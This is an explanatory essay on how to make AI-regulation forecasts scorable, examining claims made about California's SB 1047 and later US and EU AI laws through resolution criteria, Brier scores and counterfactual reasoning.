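# Predictions by AI industry figures about the effects of regulation: how to test them, and whether shared science fiction biases them

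## Who predicts what about AI regulation

For the past several years, lawmakers in the United States and Europe have been writing rules for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. People who run, fund or speak for those companies have told lawmakers that regulation will make firms leave, let China overtake the United States, deprive society of a technology it cannot easily get back, or give the state a power it never gives up. Campaigners for regulation also predict what will happen without it. Many of these predictions reach lawmakers while a bill is pending, from people who know the technology far better than lawmakers do and who have a financial stake in the result or a cause that depends on it.

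### The speakers and their stakes

The best-known voices come from the laboratories that train frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Frontier models are the most capable of their time, and laws usually identify them by the computing power used to train them. Regulation can take up a laboratory's staff time, delay its launches and expose it to legal liability. It can also help a large laboratory by requiring a licence that newcomers cannot afford, which keeps them out of the market. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, made this forecast in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, warning that licensing could become a "competitive moat". A founder who asks for regulation may therefore be as self-interested as one who opposes it.

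An AI laboratory's policy chief is responsible for getting rules the company can accept. Some openly acknowledge the pressure this creates. Lovely (2024), in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, quoted Jack Clark, then policy chief at Anthropic, as saying in September 2023, "I think the incentives of corporations are horrendously warped, including ours." Anthropic's record on regulation is mixed. The company asked for large changes to a California safety bill in 2024 and endorsed a lighter one in 2025. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been passing to members of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged that business interests had prevailed over safety in the draft.

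Investors mostly argue against regulation. At a technology summit in September 2023, Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, told a cheering audience that Silicon Valley had succeeded because it was so far from Washington. *The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to 'stifle innovation'* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports the talk and adds that Benchmark presents itself as focused on AI start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz, a larger venture firm, campaigned against the 2024 California bill in the name of "little tech". It also held stakes in OpenAI and Meta, as Lovely pointed out, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board. Lovely clearly supported the bill, but those holdings are matters of fact.

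Trade groups let companies oppose a bill without doing so in their own names. TechNet, which fought the same bill, counted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta among its members. Some people also move from industry into government. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House adviser on AI. In that role he defended a presidential order against what he called "the most onerous and excessive state regulation", as CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reported.

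The campaign groups on the other side also have stakes, because they depend on donors and attention, and frightening forecasts attract both.

### Four forecasts of harm from regulation

The most common forecast is that companies and open models will disappear. (Anyone may download an open model's trained weights, the numbers that make it work.) In June 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, asked whether the California bill would mean "the end of the Californian technology industry". He warned that without open models, "AI start-ups will just die." In September 2023 the investor Elad Gil predicted that "regulating AI will only send it overseas." Closing down and moving abroad are different outcomes, and different evidence would show them, but speakers often fail to distinguish the two.

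Another prediction is that regulation would help China get ahead in AI. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas gave the standard version in his opening remarks at a Senate hearing in September 2023, quoted by Lazzaro: "if we stifle innovation, we may enable adversaries like China to out-innovate us." The word "may" makes his prediction hard to refute. The prediction is not limited to one party or one kind of rule. When the Trump administration began restricting the release of new models in June 2026, the risk consultancy RANE warned in *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the restrictions threatened to "hand Chinese rivals a victory".

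A rarer and stronger claim is that regulation permanently destroys a capability. On this view, once work on a technology stops, the people and suppliers behind it move on and their working habits are lost, so repealing the rule does not bring the technology back. LeCun's warning contained a mild form of this claim. He said that without open models there would be no academic research on large models at all, but not that universities could never restart it. Passengers experienced the loss of a capability with Concorde, since airlines sold supersonic tickets until 2003 and none are available today, though whether regulation caused that loss is a separate question.

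The last of the four predictions is that government control of AI will become tyranny. In 2026, as Washington debated whether officials should vet models before release, the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, argued that a White House able to block a laboratory's revenue could extract concessions from it, and that these could "easily become a tool for authoritarianism". The investor Peter Thiel had made a much more extreme version of this argument in his 2025 lectures on the Antichrist. The White House made a milder one in a social media post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, denying that it was overseeing models and saying that doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

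### The forecast of harm without regulation

Others predict catastrophe, or domination by a few private owners, if governments do not regulate AI. Three prominent AI researchers and a scholar of internet law wrote in 2024, in support of the California bill, that AI could help people attack infrastructure or develop weapons, and that such risks "could emerge within years, rather than decades". On 16 September 2026, a coalition of campaign groups told the Senate in a letter that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The coalition also predicted that voluntary openness by companies would remain inadequate unless Congress added binding standards.

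Some supporters of regulation fear private domination. Teri Olle, whose organisation Economic Security California co-sponsored the 2024 bill, said that the people now deciding how safe AI should be could "fit in a minivan". When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed his state's law in July 2026, he contrasted "thoughtful guardrails" with leaving things to "a handful of actors", the Springfield Business Journal reported.

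These forecasts are about as vague as the industry's. "Within years" has no end date, and a risk can be real even if the event never happens. The families of forecasts also don't divide people into two neat camps. Gil, who expected regulation to drive AI abroad, also wrote that he regarded AI as an existential risk on a timescale of decades. Some supporters of regulation predicted only that nothing dramatic would happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in 2024 that the California bill, if passed, would not stifle progress as its critics feared.

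### Four terms, and a bakery

Suppose a town council proposes closing the high street to cars, and a baker says the closure would put her out of business within a year. She has made a conditional forecast, which is a prediction of what will happen if some condition holds. If the council rejects the plan, the condition isn't met and nobody finds out whether she was right.

Suppose instead that the council closes the street and the bakery shuts ten months later, as forecast. Closing the street may not be the cause, because flour may have doubled in price that year or a supermarket may have opened nearby. The effect of closing the street, like the effect of a law, is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which is called the counterfactual. We can't observe the counterfactual, because that would mean watching the same street over the same year with the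 cars still on it.

Evidence from other towns can help a little. Suppose councils elsewhere closed the streets outside 40 bakeries to cars, and 4 of those bakeries shut within a year. The base rate, meaning how often something happened in comparable past cases, is then 4 in 40, or 10%. Those 40 bakeries are the reference class, the set of cases that someone chose as comparable. The baker may answer that only towns without a car park nearby resemble hers. If 10 of the 40 bakeries fit that description and 3 of those shut, the base rate for her reference class is 30%, and both rates are correct.

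Neither figure measures the effect of closing a street to cars, because bakeries also fail on open streets. If 3 in 40 bakeries on open streets fail in a normal year, the closed streets had one extra failure in 40, which could easily be chance. Forecasters of AI regulation have far fewer than 40 past cases, and they disagree about which ones count.

### The laws so far

A conditional forecast can be tested only when its condition holds, so it matters which AI laws exist. California's SB 1047, the bill behind much of the alarm described above, would have required developers of models costing at least $100 million to train to give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after a heated dispute over what it would do.

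On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53 instead, a law based on disclosure. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

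Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue test and lowered the maximum fines. A developer's first violation can now cost it $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Forecasts of the act's effects made in mid-2025 were therefore about a version with maximum fines ten times as large.

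Illinois went further in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. Because the same few companies operate in all three states, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws together a de facto national standard. Not all opponents of licensing object to these laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point, so a forecast about "regulation" in general may hold for one law but not another. The federal government may still challenge state rules in court. The Justice Department has set up a task force to do so and has joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

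The European Union's AI Act is much broader. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, with duties taking effect in stages, and covers "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants or assessing loans. The duties for high-risk uses were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025 (Euronews, 2025). The postponement became law on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). It did not change other parts of the Act. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, kept 2 August 2026 as the start of its full enforcement role (ComplexDiscovery, 2026).

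President Trump first put off signing an order on frontier AI models because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead, PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported. He signed one on 2 June 2026. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing. An analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had predicted that it would work as mandatory licensing anyway. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on 26 June, he said his prediction had come true. By then, the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model, which returned on 1 July, and had asked OpenAI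 to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

Outsiders still cannot check much of this. The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found in mid-October that no outsider could say which models the framework covered. Trump and six companies reached a separate voluntary accord in September, and the companies have until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Congress has passed no frontier AI law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills in early December, none of which would override stronger state laws.

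| Measure | When its duties start | Can a forecast about it come due yet? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Never; Newsom vetoed it | No, because the condition failed |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Yes, with under a year of evidence |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* | Only for moves that companies make in advance |
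| Illinois safety law | 1 January 2027; safety plans and audits from 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine | Only for moves that companies make in advance |
| EU AI Act | In stages; high-risk duties on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to ComplexDiscovery | In part |
| US executive order | Voluntary, from June 2026 | Yes, though the framework is secret |

The first question about these predictions is whether anyone can test them, since their conditions are often not met and the counterfactual can never be observed. The second is whether the people who make them share assumptions that they took from fiction. The debate over regulation already includes claims about fiction's influence. According to Lovely, opponents of SB 1047 were eager to present the bill as the product of fears about a science-fiction robot takeover. But science fiction also has many stories about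 dissolving governments, world tyrannies and benevolent machines, and industry forecasters may have read those too.

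## Making a sweeping prediction precise enough to score

Anyone can score a forecast about a law if it includes five things: the law as written, an outcome, a threshold for that outcome, a date and a probability. The baker's forecast included the plan (closing the street), the outcome (going out of business) and the date (within a year), but no probability. It also had no threshold, so it's unclear whether she would count as out of business if she stopped baking and ran the shop as a café. She and the council need to agree on that before the year starts, because afterwards each will prefer the answer that suits them.

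Decision analysts use the clairvoyant test to check whether a prediction is precise enough to score. A prediction passes if someone who knew every future fact, but had no opinions and couldn't ask what you meant, could say whether it will come true. She could say whether OpenAI will have its headquarters in San Francisco on 31 December 2027, but not whether a law will "stifle innovation", because nobody has told her how much innovation has to disappear before it counts as stifled. A forecast's resolution criteria provide this missing information by stating in writing which observable facts make the forecast true or false, and by what date.

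California's SB 1047 is a hard example to practise on. Supporters and opponents made sweeping predictions about it, but hardly any would pass the test, and legislators kept amending the bill during the debate.

### What the bill required

Both houses of the California Legislature passed the final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) at the end of August 2024. It applied to "covered models", which took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, at a cost above $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) became responsible for the result as a new developer only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million. The most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations, according to a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), so the bill was mostly about models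 that did not exist yet.

Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan, with trade secrets blacked out. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little supervision in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

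From 2026, developers would have needed an outside audit every year. A violation that hurt someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computation, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

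LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), a record of the bill's versions, lists five amendments between 5 June and 22 August alone. A forecast made in July was about a different version from the one that reached Governor Newsom, so a forecast has to name the version to be scorable.

### What the two sides predicted

Opponents of California's AI bill predicted jail for developers, the end of open models and ruin for startups. The startup accelerator Y Combinator organised a letter warning that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. When Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicted that it would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". The Stanford computer scientist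 Fei-Fei Li wrote that the bill's "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community" and that the bill would deal "a death knell to academic AI" (Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…*).

Some opponents were more careful. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* accepted that the bill did not ban any existing open model, but predicted that it would gradually phase out open models near the frontier.

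The trade group Chamber of Progress claimed in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that the bill discriminated against new developers. OpenAI predicted in its letter opposing the bill that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that critics also said the bill could let China take the lead.

Supporters predicted that the bill would do very little harm. Wiener called it a "light touch" and told two of its main opponents that it would not drive companies away (Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*). He argued that the large laboratories had already promised to do the safety testing, so a legal duty to do it would change little. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, predicted that the bill would not hamper startups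 and would raise public confidence in AI (Bengio (2024), in *Yoshua Bengio: California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the requirements "not onerous".

Even a clairvoyant couldn't judge whether regulation had proved "not onerous" or "light touch" without a definition of those terms, and the same is true of "death knell". None of these speakers gave a date or a probability either.

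### Four claims against the text

Anyone could settle some of the dispute by reading the bill, without forecasting anything. Two days before the veto, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) compared four claims by the bill's opponents with its text.

One claim by critics was that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no use of their model could end in catastrophe. At the time, the bill required "reasonable assurance", which its text said did not mean full or practical certainty. The final version required "reasonable care", a standard courts have applied for centuries.

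Y Combinator's claim about jail came from a clause that made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Brookings explained that perjury in California means wilfully stating something you know to be false. A developer who failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed perjury, though one who lied to the state might have. The August amendments removed the clause, and an unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* of the amended text notes that no criminal penalties were left, so anyone still predicting jail in September was wrong about the bill.

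The claim that the bill covered startups and academics was a little more accurate. Li wrote that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" would have to predict every use of their models, but few of them would reach the bill's $100 million threshold for training a model. In a letter to Wiener dated 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". Brookings counted this as a misreading. The firm was half right, because the version at the time had no dollar threshold for fine-tuning, only one of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Legislators added a $10 million threshold later that month. But few startups would have done anywhere near 3 × 10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning.

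The fourth claim concerned the kill switch, and critics could point to a real ambiguity in the bill. Until June, the bill had limited a "full shutdown" to machines held by the developer or by a company operating a computing cluster. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exceptions were hard to interpret, so the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote the definition to make it clearer. Under the new definition, a developer had to be able to stop the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The words about control applied only to derivatives. Read literally, "a covered model" therefore included one whose weights strangers had already downloaded, which no developer can switch off. But the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, which suggested that downloaded copies were exempt, so a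 lawyer could have argued for either reading.

Supporters did not acknowledge the ambiguity. The committee assured the open-source community that it could "rest easy" in the same analysis that proposed the ambiguous wording. On 1 July Wiener wrote that a recent amendment had made the limit on the shutdown duty "crystal clear". Andreessen Horowitz replied that, under the text, the duty applied to all covered models "whether in the control of the developer or not". Li published her kill-switch prediction four days after that letter. Legislators did not add "controlled by a developer" to the words "a covered model" until the August amendments. Brookings judged Li's claim ambiguous for this reason, which seems fair, because the clause could be read her way when she wrote and legislators had fixed it by the time they passed the bill.

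### The opponents' best case

The strongest argument against the final bill did not rely on the shutdown clause. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, a company known for its image generator Stable Diffusion, made it the day after the last amendment in *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* (Brooks, 2024). He conceded that "no language in the bill expressly prohibits open technology," but objected that the bill made developers take precautions incompatible with giving a model away. They had to guard against misuse and dangerous modifications, and to make a model's actions traceable to it. But people who download a model can alter it and run it in private. Brooks compared tracing its outputs to "asking a paper company to monitor" what its customers write.

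He added that a jury would decide what "reasonable" meant, and only at trial. He expected developers to play safe as a result, so that "few, if any, developers choose to release open models." Andrew Ng, a founder of Google Brain, had described the same fear in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. Ng imagined that a developer takes honest precautions today, and years later "some aggressive prosecutor manages to convince a jury" that they weren't reasonable.

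Supporters of the bill supplied some of the best evidence for this argument. The bill held the original developer responsible for modified copies until someone's fine-tuning passed the threshold, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across all modifications below it. The committee cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. It also cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, which is about 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of that training data. Brookings noted that people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and accepted that a jury might therefore find it unreasonable to release a dangerous open model. Bengio conceded that compliance would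 be no "trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. The law professor Mark Lemley, interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, thought that the amendments had reduced the harm to open source but that compliance would still be a significant burden.

Brooks overstated the duty. He wrote that developers would have to "guarantee" against misuse, but the final text required reasonable care, and traceability only as far as reasonably possible. Supporters could also reply that ordinary negligence law already requires reasonable care from anyone who releases a model, so the bill added less risk than he implied. Both points weaken his forecast but don't refute it. A company's lawyers might still advise against publishing weights if a new statute directed the state's attorney general to look for this kind of carelessness. Whether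 many companies would have taken that advice is a factual question that the bill's text can't answer.

### Misreadings, wrong forecasts and different values

Y Combinator misstated the bill in its claim about jail, and a reader can correct that error by checking the text. Brooks's claim about open models was a prediction about what the law would cause, so only events, or good evidence from similar laws, could have shown it to be wrong.

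People can also be wrong about what matters, and scoring their predictions doesn't fix that. Suppose everyone agreed that SB 1047 would stop three companies from publishing their largest models. Bengio might have thought that reasonable. He wrote that he doesn't regard open source as good in all circumstances, and cited an open model that people were using to generate child pornography and that nobody could now recall. Accountable AI's *SB 1047* argues that many critics ignored the $100 million threshold, but by its reasoning the result would still have been a serious loss, because open models keep power from collecting in a few laboratories. Bengio and that commentator could agree on every forecast and still vote differently. Li's complaint that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes was also about what matters. According to Goldman, Wiener replied that other bills dealt with those.

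In practice the errors occur together. Wiener listed the prediction that companies would leave California among his opponents' "false" claims, as though he could refute it by quoting the bill. The prediction did depend partly on the bill, because Y Combinator had assumed that a company could escape the duties by moving to another state. Wiener replied that they applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the text contained no such link to the state, and the bill's definition of a developer doesn't mention California. So the two sides disagreed about whether leaving would have helped a company. But even if Wiener was right about the law, he still had to forecast what companies would do, and they might have left out of irritation or because they misread the bill as Y Combinator had.

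### Two predictions, rewritten

Take Brooks's prediction first: "few, if any, developers choose to release open models." To make it scorable, someone has to fill in each gap.

"The law" means the bill's final text, and the forecast applies only if Newsom signs it by his deadline of 30 September 2024. The bill left small models alone, so for "open models" the question should count only covered models whose weights anyone can download. The definition of "developers" determines whether Brooks would be wrong if a Chinese laboratory published the weights of a huge model but every American company had stopped. He was worried about American users relying on "a handful of firms", so perhaps a Chinese model would have eased his worry. But his argument was about developers who feared a Californian jury, and it seems truer to that argument to count only companies with headquarters in the United States.

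"Few, if any" needs a number, and fewer than three is a fair guess at what he meant. For the date, the calendar year 2026 makes sense because the bill's audits and its main penalties would have started that January. Finally, someone has to judge. Companies often keep their training costs secret, so the criteria should name an outside source, such as Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the computing power behind large models and whose figures Andreessen Horowitz used in its letter. The result is clumsier than the original:

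*If Governor Newsom signs the final text of SB 1047 by 30 September 2024, fewer than three developers with headquarters in the United States will publish downloadable weights for a covered model during 2026, going by Epoch AI's estimates as of 31 March 2027. Probability: 0.9.*

The 0.9 is invented, because only Brooks could say how confident he was. He wrote that the uncertainty "will mean" this result, which sounds close to certain.

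The clairvoyant could answer this question, but Brooks might well object that it doesn't capture his prediction. He cared most about the researchers and small businesses who build on open models, and the question counts publishers instead of users. The forecast could come true even if two excellent open models sustained that whole community. It could also come true for reasons unrelated to the law, for example if hardly anyone could afford to give away a model that cost $100 million.

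Wiener, one of the supporters, predicted that mandatory safety testing would not "cause companies to locate elsewhere". He said this on 1 July about an earlier version, so he would first have to agree to stand by it for the final text. "Companies" could mean thousands of firms, so a short list is better. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would be suitable because they all had their headquarters in California and were likely to train covered models.

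"Locate elsewhere" is hard to apply without a definition. Andreessen Horowitz named Apple and Tesla among the companies that had sought refuge from California. Tesla moved its headquarters to Texas, but Apple kept its own in California and, in 2021, announced plans for a $1 billion campus in North Carolina. If leaving means moving headquarters, Apple didn't leave. An advantage of this rule is that anyone can check it.

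Another tempting measure comes from Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), where Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in the state. That number would fall if a French newcomer pushed a Californian firm off the list, though nobody had moved. So headquarters it is:

*If Governor Newsom signs the final text of SB 1047 by 30 September 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta will all still have their headquarters in California on 31 December 2027. Probability: 0.95.*

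This version loses more of Wiener's claim than the first rewriting did. His claim was about cause, but here a company that moved for lower taxes would count against him. The question also omits founders who start their companies in Texas rather than moving them there, and the engineers OpenAI expected to leave. It doesn't test whether the bill was "light touch", since a laboratory could spend heavily on compliance without moving its headquarters. It is also too easy, because large companies seldom move their headquarters, and Wiener would probably have been right whether the bill's burden was light or heavy.

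The usual remedy is to replace the broad question with several narrow ones. For "light touch", these might be how much the four companies spend on compliance as a share of training costs, how many months pass between finishing a model and releasing it, and how many new AI companies register in California. No single question captures the phrase, but someone who correctly expected a light touch should do well on most of them. Both sides should agree on the questions before the law takes effect, so that neither can choose them to fit the results.

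Because Newsom vetoed the bill, neither rewritten forecast has an outcome to score. After the veto, Ng wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that open source "came closer to taking a major blow than many people realize," a claim that also can't be tested against later events.

One prediction in the dispute was about the growth of computing power, so it did not depend on whether Newsom signed the bill. Andreessen Horowitz expected the number of models over the bill's thresholds to at least triple within the year. The forecast has a number and a rough date, but it misapplies the bill's thresholds. The firm started from three existing models that had used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That threshold was for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, and Wiener had pointed out that no publicly released model had reached 10²⁶. The starting count under the bill's definition was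 therefore zero, and tripling it would still give zero.

### Keeping score

Suppose Newsom had signed the bill and five American developers had published the weights of covered models in 2026. The event in the first rewritten forecast, that fewer than three developers would do so, would not have happened. How wrong would a person who gave it a probability of 0.9 have been?

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 and a forecast of 0.2 scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. If it does happen, they score (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Someone who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25 every time, so 0.25 is a useful score to beat.

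Squaring the gap means that forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they believe. Suppose a lobbyist privately thinks that an event has a 70% chance. If she says 0.7, she expects to score 0.09 seven times in ten and 0.49 three times in ten, an average of 0.21. If she rounds up to "certain" for effect, she expects to score 0 seven times in ten and 1 three times in ten, an average of 0.30. In general, someone who believes *q* and states *p* expects a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event, and she can't change it. The first is the penalty for exaggerating, and it is zero only when she states her actual belief. This penalty only restrains people who expect somebody to keep score, and even then a lobbyist may gladly accept an extra 0.09 if her forecast helps to defeat a bill.

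A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Perfectly calibrated forecasters who say 0.9 will still be wrong one time in ten, and they will then get the same score, 0.81, as a poorly calibrated forecaster who also said 0.9.

Evidence of a forecaster's skill builds up slowly. Suppose two forecasters answer yes-or-no questions, always with 80% confidence. One is skilled and picks the right side 80% of the time, while the other guesses and is right half the time. One correct forecast is only 1.6 times as probable from the skilled forecaster as from the guesser (0.8 ÷ 0.5), so it is weak evidence of who made it. A record of 16 correct forecasts out of 20 is about 47 times as probable from the skilled forecaster, so you can be fairly confident who produced it.

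That calculation is valid only if the 20 forecasts are independent, and forecasts about AI laws often aren't. Someone who misread the shutdown clause of SB 1047 and based 20 predictions on it (about Meta, about universities, about startups) would get all 20 wrong because of one mistake. Those 20 misses would be about as much evidence as a single miss. Comparing forecasters fairly also requires that they answer the same questions. A person who forecasts only that large companies will keep their headquarters where they are can get an excellent average score without knowing anything about regulation.

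## What would have happened without the law

A Brier score measures how well someone predicted events. To learn what a law did, we also have to estimate what would have happened without it. Even if Newsom had signed SB 1047 and Wiener's forecast about company headquarters had come true, the forecast's good Brier score wouldn't have shown that the bill did no harm.

### Where the comparison breaks down

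Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so forecasts about the bill's effects have no outcome to be checked against. The veto did meet the condition for testing forecasts of harm without regulation, such as scholars' 2024 warning that serious risks "could emerge within years." But California passed SB 53 twelve months later, which complicated that test.

When a bill does pass, comparing places that have the law with places that don't can give a misleading estimate of its effects, because legislatures don't adopt laws at random. California writes rules for AI companies partly because it has so many of them, so a simple comparison with Wyoming would make it look as if strict AI laws attract AI companies.

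Economists often estimate a law's effect with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose AI employment grew by 12% a year in each of two states. One state passes a law, and the next year employment grows by 10% there and by 13% in the other state. The estimated effect of the law is the difference, a loss of three percentage points of growth. The method assumes that the two states would have kept growing at the same rate as each other without the law, which nobody can check directly.

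### Warnings that change the law

In 2025, technology companies told California's politicians that they would leave if the state restricted AI. Wong (2025) reported in *State Yields on AI Laws* that some politicians then weakened or dropped their bills. Governor Newsom vetoed Assembly Bill 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably do things such as encourage self-harm. TechNet and other trade groups had urged the public to ask for that veto, arguing that the bill would harm innovation and cause students to fall behind.

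The companies may have been serious about leaving under the original bills, and stayed only because legislators believed them and backed down. Or they may have been bluffing and would have stayed anyway. The record would look the same in either case, so nobody can use it to decide how seriously to take the next threat.

It isn't even certain that the threats worked. Activists told Wong that the threats appeared to have worked, but Newsom wrote in his veto message that he feared the bill would unintentionally stop minors from using AI tools at all. He might well have written the same message if he had given in to the threats.

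Warnings about dangerous AI are also hard to test, because people may act on them and prevent the harm. If a campaigner predicts an AI-assisted attack on a power grid and a laboratory tightens its safeguards in response, the attack may never happen and the campaigner will look alarmist. Warnings can also help cause what they predict. Investors who keep hearing that start-ups are leaving a state may stop funding start-ups there, whatever its laws require.

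A forecaster can partly solve this by giving separate probabilities for different versions of a bill. A trade group might give a 60% chance of a major company leaving if the bill passes as introduced, and a 10% chance if legislators remove the liability clause. If they remove it, the second forecast applies, and the group can't claim afterwards that its warning about the original bill also covered the amended law.

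### Products that nobody sees

A regulator can count the fines it imposes, but it can't easily count the products that developers abandoned before telling anyone about them. Opponents of regulation are right that some of its costs are therefore hidden, but so are some of its benefits, because an attack that a safety test prevented doesn't appear in any statistics either.

Researchers can identify a product missing from one place if it was released in another. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with their American releases, the companies delayed or withheld 11% in the European Union and 7% in the United Kingdom. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26% of its releases in the EU. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68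 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, above all to data protection law.

The researchers inferred the causes from public sources, which is a weakness because a company with an unfinished product may prefer to blame EU rules. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, blamed data protection rules for the whole 11%, although GovAI attributed nine of the 68 cases to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language.

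Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, yet Britain had fewer delays. According to GovAI, this is probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. If so, a forecast based only on a law's text will miss part of its effect. The delays became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model.

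The study found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months, and regulators couldn't yet enforce them. The method also couldn't detect a model that nobody had trained, because that model would be missing from America too.

### "If the law passes" and "because the law passes"

Even a perfect forecast of what will happen if a law passes can be misleading about the law's effect. Imagine 100 equally likely versions of next year. In 20 of them, a serious AI accident frightens the public, and legislators pass a strict AI law in 16 of those 20. They pass the same law in only 8 of the 80 versions without an accident. Investors don't care about the law, so whether or not it passes, investment in AI start-ups falls sharply in half of the versions with an accident and in one in eight of those without.

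| | Law passes | Investment falls | Law fails | Investment falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| No accident | 8 | 1 | 72 | 9 |
| All years | 24 | 9 (38%) | 76 | 11 (14%) |

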